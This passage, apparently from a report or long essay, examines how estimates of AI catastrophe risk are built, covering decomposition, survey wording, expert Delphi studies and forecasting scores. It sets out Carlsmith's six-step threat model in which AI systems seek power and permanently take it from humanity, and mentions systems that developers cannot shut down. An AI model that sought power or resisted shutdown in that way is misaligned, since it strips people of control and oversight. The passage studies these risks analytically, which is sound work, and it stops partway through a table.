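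The same model shows a larger effect from requiring a company to wait before using each new AI model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a waiting period of 14 days. If it continued this throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects, AI able to take over AI research completely would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Without the model, few people would guess that a 14-day wait could matter more than a six-week delay, which it does because the wait applies again with every new AI model.

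These are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on the forecasters' assumptions about how fast AI improves itself. The AI Futures Project also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so a finding that Anthropic's delay achieves little suits its case. Days of delay are only one measure of what Anthropic is trying to achieve. Six more weeks of security work could make a catastrophe less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day.

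## Whether a formula beats the person who feeds it

Every calculation of the risk of AI catastrophe has relied on guessed inputs, and the people guessing have the same biases as everyone else. Defenders of explicit arithmetic say it still helps, because people are worse at combining their guesses than at making them. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since the 1950s, mostly on questions whose answers later became known.

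### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl began this research with a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and formulas predicted measurable outcomes, such as how professors would rate a graduate student, from information like test scores and grades. The formulas did better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, though they did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

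*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a typical case from the University of Oregon's psychology department. In 1969 the professors rated 111 graduate students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). A formula combining each student's admission test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.38 with these ratings. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 students.

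Squaring each correlation shows that the formula accounted for about 14% of the variation and the committee for about 4%. Both shares are low, and a dean who saw similar figures told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the dean was assuming the remaining variation could be predicted, when much of a 20-year-old's future depends on chance.

The formula's weights came from the ratings of half of these students. Dawes also tried converting the three measures to a common scale and weighting them equally, and the correlation rose to 0.48.

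Crude formulas can work in private life too. Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones fought more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy ones did the opposite. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises asking couples about their happiness before they start counting. In one study that asked afterwards, the correlation was much higher than in an earlier one. One participant decided to get a divorce after seeing her totals, so doing a calculation can change the judgement it is supposed to check.

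### Replacing judges with their own rules

The experiments closest to the problem of AI catastrophe used formulas built only from the judge's own opinions. Armstrong (2001) reviews this method in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*. A researcher collects many of an expert's predictions, uses statistics to find the weights that best reproduce them, and then makes new predictions with those weights instead of asking the expert. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the original predictions came true.

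The formulas were usually more accurate than the people they imitated, odd as that seems. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used a personality test to predict whether patients would be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis, and the formulas outperformed 26 of them. When 80 graduate students at Illinois predicted other students' grades, the formulas outperformed all 80. The table gives correlations with the true outcomes in four comparisons that Dawes summarises.

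| What people predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Dawes knew of only one published exception to the rule that formulas imitating people's judgments beat the people themselves. Forty-three bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the firms on average, while the formulas that imitated them were right about 72%. The formulas did better than the officers when another psychologist put the ratios on a more suitable scale before fitting them. Using only the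 ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities gave the right answer for 80% of the firms, better than the officers or the formulas.

The usual explanation is that a formula is consistent. A tired admissions officer may give 6 out of 10 on Friday to an application they would have given 8 on Monday, but a formula would give it 7 on both days. If the correct score is 5, the formula is wrong by two points every time, because it removes the scatter in the officer's judgements but keeps the bias.

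How much this helps depends on what kind of error the judge makes:

average squared error = bias² + scatter².

Suppose one judge has a bias of 1 point and a typical scatter of 3, and another has a bias of 3 and a scatter of 1. Both have an average squared error of 10. A perfectly consistent imitation of the first judge would reduce that error to 1, but an imitation of the second would reduce it only to 9.

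The experiments provide little evidence about a judge of the second kind, because a correlation ignores any error that is the same in every case. If the psychologists had overstated every patient's chance of psychosis by 20 percentage points, their correlation would have stayed the same. Dawes defended the measure by arguing that most social decisions are choices of the best of several options, so only the ranking matters. That's reasonable for admitting students, but a government that wants to know whether AI poses a 0.1% or a 10% risk also needs the right level.

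The column for random weights is the most surprising. For each study, Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, made up 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each factor should count for or against. On average, these did about as well as the formulas that imitated experts, or better. So people contributed by knowing which factors to look at and whether each counted for or against, while the experts' sense of how much each factor mattered added little.

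Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients would live. A formula that combined the individual features the doctors had noted in each biopsy did predict survival, but researchers had fitted it to these patients' actual survival times.

Unaided judgement still has value. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) analysed 259 prediction tasks from 78 papers and found that people were fairly accurate on average.

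### Breaking an estimate into parts

People who calculate the risk from AI usually split one hard estimate into several easier ones and combine them with a formula, a method called decomposition. They seldom fit a formula to dozens of past judgements.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested this on 151 students at the Wharton School in Philadelphia. Some students answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Others answered smaller questions, such as what share of people smoked cigarettes, how many they smoked a day and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes. The researchers then did the arithmetic. Two of the researchers and another professor had written the smaller questions before any of the three knew the answers.

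The study measured error as a ratio, so an answer five times too high and one five times too low both scored 5. In the first group of students, the median error on the tobacco question was 103 for those who guessed directly and 2.1 for those who answered the component questions. The gap was smaller in the other two groups, at 18 against 7.4 and 9 against 5.7. Decomposition did worse in only one of 13 comparisons, and by a tiny amount. Decomposition made little difference for the number of American families, which students could already guess to within about 40%.

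One question was how many postcards Philadelphia high-school students sent to a radio station for a contest. The correct answer was 66.5 million, but the published paper misprinted it as 66.5 billion, or about 17 handwritten postcards for every person then alive. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports that other researchers later cited the larger number without questioning it.

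Their own experiment gave less encouraging results. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and compared direct and decomposed answers to ten questions.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Typical error, direct | Typical error, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
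| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
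| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six large quantities, although the gains for shoes and trousers could be due to chance. It made estimates worse for three of the four small ones, and much worse for the number of Argentine immigrants. To estimate that number in parts, people had to estimate the population of the United States, which the typical person got wrong by a factor of about two. Splitting the question put a very large number into a problem that didn't contain one, and people disagreed about each part as much as about the whole.

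Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin found no benefit from decomposition in a 1993 experiment. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the three researchers had avoided the population problem by telling participants the correct figure, and participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, though this evidently didn't improve their answers.

Calculating slightly reduced overconfidence in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, though critics worry that it makes people too sure of themselves. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 11% did. Those who answered each question in parts expected 33%, and 9% did. But they had seen how shaky each number was. Someone who reads only the final result hasn't, so these figures don't show whether readers will mistake a guess for a measurement.

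### When errors cancel and when they compound

The experiments disagree partly because multiplying guesses can reduce an error or enlarge it. Suppose an analyst multiplies six inputs, each equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some of the overestimates and underestimates will cancel out.

| Inputs that are too high | Chance | Error in the product |
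|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | none |
| 2 or 4 | 47% | 2.25 times too low or too high |
| 1 or 5 | 19% | about 5 times too low or too high |
| 0 or 6 | 3% | about 11 times too low or too high |

In 78% of cases, the product is off by a factor of 2.25 or less. That is worse than the error in any single input, so the errors only partly cancel. Using the formula would greatly improve the estimate of someone whose direct guess about tobacco was off by a factor of 103, but would worsen the estimate of someone who already knew roughly how many families there were.

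Now suppose the analyst is a pessimist who overstates every input by half. Nothing cancels, and the product is

1.5^6 ≈ 11.4

times too high. If a disaster requires six steps that each have a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, its true probability is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. An analyst who puts each step at 75% will calculate 18%. None of the six guesses looks outrageous, and the arithmetic is correct. An optimist who understated every step by the same factor would get about 0.14%. Many estimates of AI risk multiply a chain of probabilities in this way.

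This is why MacGregor and Armstrong advise splitting a question only if the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier and the errors in the parts don't tend to run in the same direction. They suggest using different experts for different parts, which would stop one person's temperament from affecting every input. Using different experts would help less if they had all read the same books or worked in the same field.

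Decomposition can be useful even with a shared bias. If it gives an answer 11 times too high, that is still better than a direct guess that is 100 times too high. For AI catastrophe, though, nobody knows how large either error is.

### Splitting up probabilities

The questions about tobacco and wheat asked for quantities. Estimates of catastrophe also involve probabilities, and for those the way the parts fit together makes a large difference. One method splits a probability according to whether some related event happens. Someone who wants the chance that a train will be late might consider snowy and clear days separately:

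P(late) = P(snow) × P(late if snow) + P(no snow) × P(late if no snow).

If there is a 50% chance of snow, and the train is late on 60% of snowy days and 20% of clear ones, the answer is 40%. Suppose the person knows the chance of snow, but their guesses for snowy and clear days each have a typical random error of 10 percentage points. The errors partly cancel in the average, leaving a typical error of

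√(0.5² × 10² + 0.5² × 10²) ≈ 7 percentage points.

If both guesses are 10 points too high, their average is also 10 points too high. Averaging reduces random error but not a bias the guesses share, and multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes a shared bias grow.

The method has some experimental support. In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions more accurately and reliably when they used the method. The researchers attribute the gain to smaller random errors, which is also how Dawes explains the success of formulas that imitate judges.

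Much less evidence exists about multiplying the probabilities of events that must all happen. A forum post, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, draws on a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how few researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with ordinary ones. The successes they found mostly involved time series, where forecasters estimated the long-term trend and the seasonal pattern separately. Lawrence and colleagues thought that many proposals for decomposition rested on faith, or on its leaving a record that others can inspect. Such a record let a reader find Bostrom's mistake about future lives, but it doesn't by itself make a forecast accurate.

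The post suggests that four forecasters could fill the gap by making 70 forecasts, some decomposed and some not, in less than six hours of work. A commenter pointed out that even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because people who split up a question also tend to think about it longer.

### What calculating does to sympathy

A formula could improve people's estimates and still make them care less. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Those who read about one little girl and saw her picture gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave an average of $1.17.

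Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among them, gifts in response to the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, the researchers put people in a calculating frame of mind instead of an emotional one. They told The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that insight in this situation "seems to breed callousness", and they conclude that careful thought weakens sympathy for one victim without creating any for the many.

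The lesson made people more consistent, since they gave about the same in both cases, but it did so by making them give less. If calculating had the same effect on people who think about AI catastrophe, they might become less upset by a story about one family and no more concerned about eight billion deaths.

Later evidence casts doubt on the starting point, that people give more to an identifiable victim. Maier and colleagues tried to replicate the research in 2024 and found no sign of this effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replication attempts. They estimated that the effect explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) tested 2,003 Americans in a repeat of a related 2005 experiment. It found no difference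 in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

If people don't reliably give more to one named child, calculation has no extra generosity to suppress. The original experiments were also a poor test of explicit arithmetic, because donors didn't work out how many lives their money might save and could then give whatever they liked. Officials who have agreed in advance to follow a calculation don't need to feel sympathy in proportion to the result.

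### Gigerenzer's case for simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accepts that formulas can outperform experts but disputes what people should conclude from this. He distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't. Multiplying probabilities is the right approach to roulette. Gigerenzer argues that under uncertainty, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can do better than an elaborate calculation.

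When an analyst estimates many inputs from little data, the formula fits random quirks in that data and fails on new cases. A simple rule is less flexible, so it may be somewhat biased, but it has fewer estimates that can go wrong.

Gigerenzer's favourite example is investment. In 2009 the finance researchers Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 sophisticated ways of choosing a portfolio with dividing the money equally. None was consistently better than the equal split. They estimated that a standard method would need about 500 years of data to beat it for a portfolio of 50 assets.

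The studies that Dawes collected fit this argument well. Statistically estimated weights predicted neurosis or psychosis better than equal weights did, where researchers had data on 11 test scores for 861 patients, but equal weights did better at predicting grades, where there were ten measures and only 90 students. Dawes thought that estimated weights were worth using only with at least 15 or 20 cases for each measure.

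On this view, a formula with many inputs is a poor way to assess the risk of an AI catastrophe, since there have been no cases. Jones's model of AI spending might be less useful than a rule such as "do not release an AI system that its developers cannot shut down", which doesn't require estimating a probability or putting a value on a human life.

But the simple rules Gigerenzer defends, such as dividing money equally or comparing a firm's assets with its liabilities, are explicit formulas, so his argument doesn't defend gut feeling. Researchers also know that these rules work because they checked them against what happened to the portfolios and the firms, which nobody can do with rules about AI catastrophe. "Carry on until something goes wrong" is just as simple as the rule about shutting systems down, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires some view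 of how likely a catastrophe is and whether people could recover from it, and the rule was supposed to avoid those questions.

### What carries over to AI catastrophe

A formula for AI catastrophe can't be fitted to past catastrophes and has no track record. Dawes considered a milder version of this problem. Universities would like to admit the students who will have the most fulfilling careers, but they can't define a fulfilling career precisely and would have to wait decades to measure one. He recommended a formula anyway. If people know which factors matter and in which direction, adding the factors up should still be better than weighing them by feel.

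Critics said that formulas might fail on important long-term questions, and Dawes answered that the critics had produced no examples in 25 years. The distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and there was no reason to think that intuition would lose less accuracy than a formula. That is a fair challenge to anyone who would rather trust a gut feeling about AI, but both methods could still be nearly useless.

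The direction of each factor is also less certain than in admissions. Professors agreed that good grades counted in an applicant's favor, but some people who work on AI safety accuse one another of increasing the danger. Random weights worked in the experiments only because someone had already given every factor the right sign. A formula with the wrong sign would err more consistently than a person.

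A 1974 dispute in Denver offers a more practical model. The police department wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker. Civil-liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries, and both sides found ballistics experts to support them. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the main goals were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. They then asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those three points without recommending one. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way was more effective than the old one and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

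This worked without anyone knowing the correct weights. The arithmetic kept a question about values separate from a question about physics, so the people best able to answer each one could do so. A government could treat AI safety measures the same way, asking the public or its representatives what matters and asking engineers what each measure would do. But the ballistics experts knew how bullets behave, whereas engineers rating a measure against an AI system that doesn't exist yet would partly be guessing.

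Ranking several safety measures is closer to what the successful formulas did than calculating the probability of a catastrophe or the share of GDP to spend on preventing one. A bias that raised every measure's score by the same amount would not change the ranking, but the same bias in a probability would distort any budget based on it.

Researchers could test decomposition on questions about AI that will have answers within a year, such as whether a model will pass a particular safety test. If forecasters who split up the questions did better than those who judged them whole, that would be some reason to use the method for catastrophe too. But people who forecast next year's test results well might not have the right inputs for an event that has never happened.

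## How bias enters through the probability estimates

The probability in a calculation about AI catastrophe usually starts as someone's answer to a question, such as an expert's response to a survey. An analyst then picks a figure from the results and multiplies it by the value of what could be lost. The expert's answer depends on what they know about AI, but also on the wording of the question, the units of the answer and the other items listed. These effects change the number itself, unlike probability weighting, which distorts how people act on a number they have read.

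### The wording of the question

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed slightly in the cause or period specified.

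| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The highest estimates were for the narrowest cause, losing control of AI. That is only one way AI advances could end humanity, since people could also use AI to build weapons, so the third probability cannot logically be higher than the first. Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, and the gap between their means is larger than chance would easily explain. The travellers made a similar mistake when they offered more for terrorism insurance on one flight than for insurance on a whole trip. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier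 to imagine.

The choice of average matters even more than the wording. For the first question, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The mean is the right figure for someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be correct, but the median better describes a typical researcher's estimate.

Polls of the public also let people choose which figure to quote. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans gave a median chance of about 15% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, though the most common answer was about 1%. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a sceptic the second.

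Wording also changes the dates that researchers expect. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers for the year by which AI would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked the other half for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), from an earlier survey in the same series, reported a similar gap. Both surveys averaged the two results, which gives a single date for a model to use, but Grace and colleagues say they do not know which form of question is more accurate.

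Estimates also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of Grace and colleagues' first question. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. But the Harvard survey also took place more than two years later, had people choose a band instead of giving their own number, and added a qualification to the question, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

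*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This is a reason to give more weight to people who have thought hard about the danger, but doing so could also introduce bias. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities. They may have learned something the others had not, or they may have read about the subject because they were already worried.

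### Percentages or odds

A much larger difference appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the way people gave their answers. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then gave their estimate for each risk in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI was now 1 in 30 million.

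Multiplying each answer by the world's population shows how far apart they are:

2% × 8 billion = 160 million expected deaths

8 billion ÷ 30 million ≈ 267 expected deaths.

The second figure is about the number of people on a large airliner. A government spending $310 billion a year on AI safety would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 11,000 a year to break even on American lives. That might be possible if the risk is 2%, but not if the whole risk is 1 in 30 million.

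The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it does not show how much the format alone mattered. Someone who has just read the odds of dying from lightning may decide that human extinction must be less likely than that. Someone given an empty percentage box may think only of whole numbers, since 1 in 30 million would be 0.0000033%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than a "1 in 20" chance, which suggests that the format plays some part. Someone who wants to express slight concern might therefore need a much smaller probability when answering in odds. Giving one group the same ten examples as percentages would separate the two effects.

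Grace and colleagues describe this result as an extreme example and accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree. They expect expertise and mathematical training to reduce it. People who already hold a considered view can convert it between formats, whereas many members of the public are probably making up a number on the spot. Still, an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of about 600.

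The public's answers are better evidence about the survey than about AI. A smaller estimate is not necessarily more careful. Defending odds of 1 in 30 million requires very strong reasons to rule out nearly every route to disaster, and few college graduates could have had such reasons.

### What a list leaves out

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how a list of possibilities affects people's estimates. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show the ways something can fail. Theirs showed why a car might not start. People estimated what share of failures came from each of six named causes, such as the battery or the fuel system, and from "all other problems".

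People who saw the complete tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three causes 39% in total, so the second group should have put about 47% (39% + 7.8%) under "all other problems". They put only 14% there and moved most of the rest to the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. People also gave a cause a larger total share when the tree showed it as two branches.

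One explanation is that missing causes do not come to mind. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that this could not account for everything. They proposed that people begin by dividing the probability equally among the categories in front of them, then adjust towards what they believe but stop too soon. A simple way to write this is

stated probability = (1 − a) × belief + a × (1 ÷ n),

where n is the number of categories and a is the strength of the pull towards an equal split. Suppose someone believes that an outcome has a 1% chance, and a is one quarter. With two categories, such as "happens" and "does not happen", the stated probability is 0.75% + 12.5%, or about 13%. With five categories it is 0.75% + 5%, or about 6%.

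In Fox and Clemen's experiments, people tended to spread probability evenly across the possibilities they were given. This bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it affected even leading specialists in decision analysis. It matters for AI because someone has to list the possible disasters before experts can estimate their probabilities. Experts may overlook dangers that a short list omits, and their estimate of the total risk may rise as the list gets longer.

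### Twenty-four risks in one study

The largest recent list is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI-designed weapons. For 18 of the risks, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no additional precautions. The average was above 5% for the other six.

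A reader who saw only those figures might multiply them. If the risks were independent, with 18 at exactly 10% and six at 5%, the chance of avoiding all of them would be

0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 11%,

which leaves an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion, because they did not ask about the risks jointly and the outcomes are probably correlated.

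The correlation between the catastrophes could greatly affect the chance of at least one occurring. The highest single estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. If the other catastrophes occurred only in futures where this one did, the chance of at least one would also be 21.5%. The published averages are therefore consistent with a chance of anywhere from about one in five to near certainty.

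Correlation does not remove every difficulty, however. Adding the probabilities gives the average number of categories in which a catastrophe would occur, whether or not the risks are independent:

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1.

Taken literally, the experts' estimates mean they expected at least two of the 24 categories to produce a catastrophe within five years. Some of these catastrophes could be the same event, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, which could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Asking the experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe would have shown how much they thought the categories overlapped.

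No single expert necessarily held all these views either. Each person estimated only the risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. The researchers acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own field, but the opposite happened with overreliance on AI. It came eighth out of 24 when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only 20th according to the people who rated its severity.

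Fox and Clemen's finding also applies to the harm scale. For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An equal split would put 20% on "catastrophic", close to the highest average in the study. If experts gave an equal split one quarter of the weight in their answers, even an expert who thought a catastrophe impossible would have given it 5%. The experts may have meant every point they assigned, so this does not prove that the estimates are inflated. Giving a second panel a different number of levels could test for this bias.

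The top level also combined very different harms. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses and equally broad damage to things like democracy. At the usual $10 million for a statistical life, a million deaths are worth

1 million × $10 million = $10 trillion,

or 100 times the financial threshold. By that standard, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. A 10% chance of a million deaths means 100,000 expected deaths, but a 10% chance of the financial loss is equivalent to only 1,000. Experts who gave the same percentage could have had either in mind.

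Saeri and colleagues recognise that the harms at each level might not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Any single scale for deaths, money and democracy would be imprecise, and that imprecision builds a form of scope neglect into the answers. An analyst who reads that a risk is "10% catastrophic" still doesn't know what size of catastrophe the expert was picturing.

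Using these percentages as the chance that AI kills a large share of humanity would be a serious mistake. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in a forecasting tournament that set its threshold at about 800 million deaths. Differences in who took part could explain some of the gap, but the tournament also asked about an event at least 800 times as deadly.

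### When the answers enter a model

Models of a particular danger can avoid broad categories by asking experts about each part of it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. Each one calculates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

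If 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year. The researchers first used crime reports and case studies to estimate these inputs for attackers without useful AI, then estimated how the inputs would change as AI improved.

The researchers described levels of AI ability using standard tests such as Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. They ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs, assuming that criminals had an AI able to solve a puzzle of a given difficulty. An AI that can solve harder puzzles should usually be more useful to a criminal.

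One expert gave identical estimates for easy and hard tasks. This resembles the bird survey, except that the expert answered for both levels of difficulty and could have compared them. The expert may have had a good reason; perhaps the puzzles did not test the hardest part of the attack. Even so, the model is supposed to convert test scores into expected damage, and with this expert's answers a better score would not change the expected damage.

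The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they would do, than about probabilities. Estimates of 20% and 60% for the chance of success differ by a factor of three, and no probability can exceed 100%, but estimates of damage have no upper limit. The experts also disagreed more about harder tasks, so their estimates were least certain for the most capable AI.

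Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact results to make decisions for now. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see exactly where they disagree. Explicit arithmetic can serve this modest purpose even if the final figure is inaccurate.

### Carlsmith's six steps

An attack in these models succeeds only if every essential step succeeds. In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same structure for the largest AI risk. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

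| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that does not seek power than a flawed one that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
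| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that reviewers who used the same steps reached different probabilities. Their answers ranged from far below 1% to more than 70%. The reviewers could see from the formula where they disagreed, but using it did little to narrow their differences.

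Few people could say with confidence whether a step's probability is 40% or 50%, yet differences of that size explain part of the range. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises the result to about 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 1.8%.

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to such chains, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A writer can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. His example is from August 2015, when the political forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave each stage about a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 2%, but Trump won it the next year.

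One success does not prove that 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The flaw is clearer in the later stages. A candidate who had survived the first four would have been much stronger than Silver's readers imagined in 2015, so the chance of surviving the fifth should have been well above 50%. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and to revise everything else accordingly. They are also reluctant to assign 98% to any step, and may forget that an event can occur by a route that skips some of them.

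If Carlsmith's chain has these flaws, 5% is too low. But people also tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, and writing down the steps corrects that mistake. Which error is larger depends on how well the person has imagined each step, and readers can't tell that from the finished calculation.

A useful check is to list what must go right for humanity to be safe, rather than what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Suppose six things must go right, such as developers noticing a dangerous system and governments agreeing to stop it. If each has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones have gone right, the chance of safety is 0.9^6, or 53%, and the risk is 47%. Someone who accepts both this list and Carlsmith's has to explain why Carlsmith's gives a risk of 5% and this one gives 47%.

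Developers face a version of this problem when they try to show that an AI system is safe. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only about 90% certain. They add that simple methods of combining the claims often assume, without good reason, that the claims are independent.

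The way a calculation is broken down can bias its result before anyone chooses a number. Dividing a disaster into steps that must all happen tends to make it look unlikely, as Carlsmith's critics complain, while listing many separate ways it could happen tends to make it look likely, as in the Delphi study.

### How earlier predictions scored

Forecasters can check their shorter-term predictions against what happened, which nobody can do with an estimate of human extinction. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, either experts in particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025.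 The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about how well AI would do in particular tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
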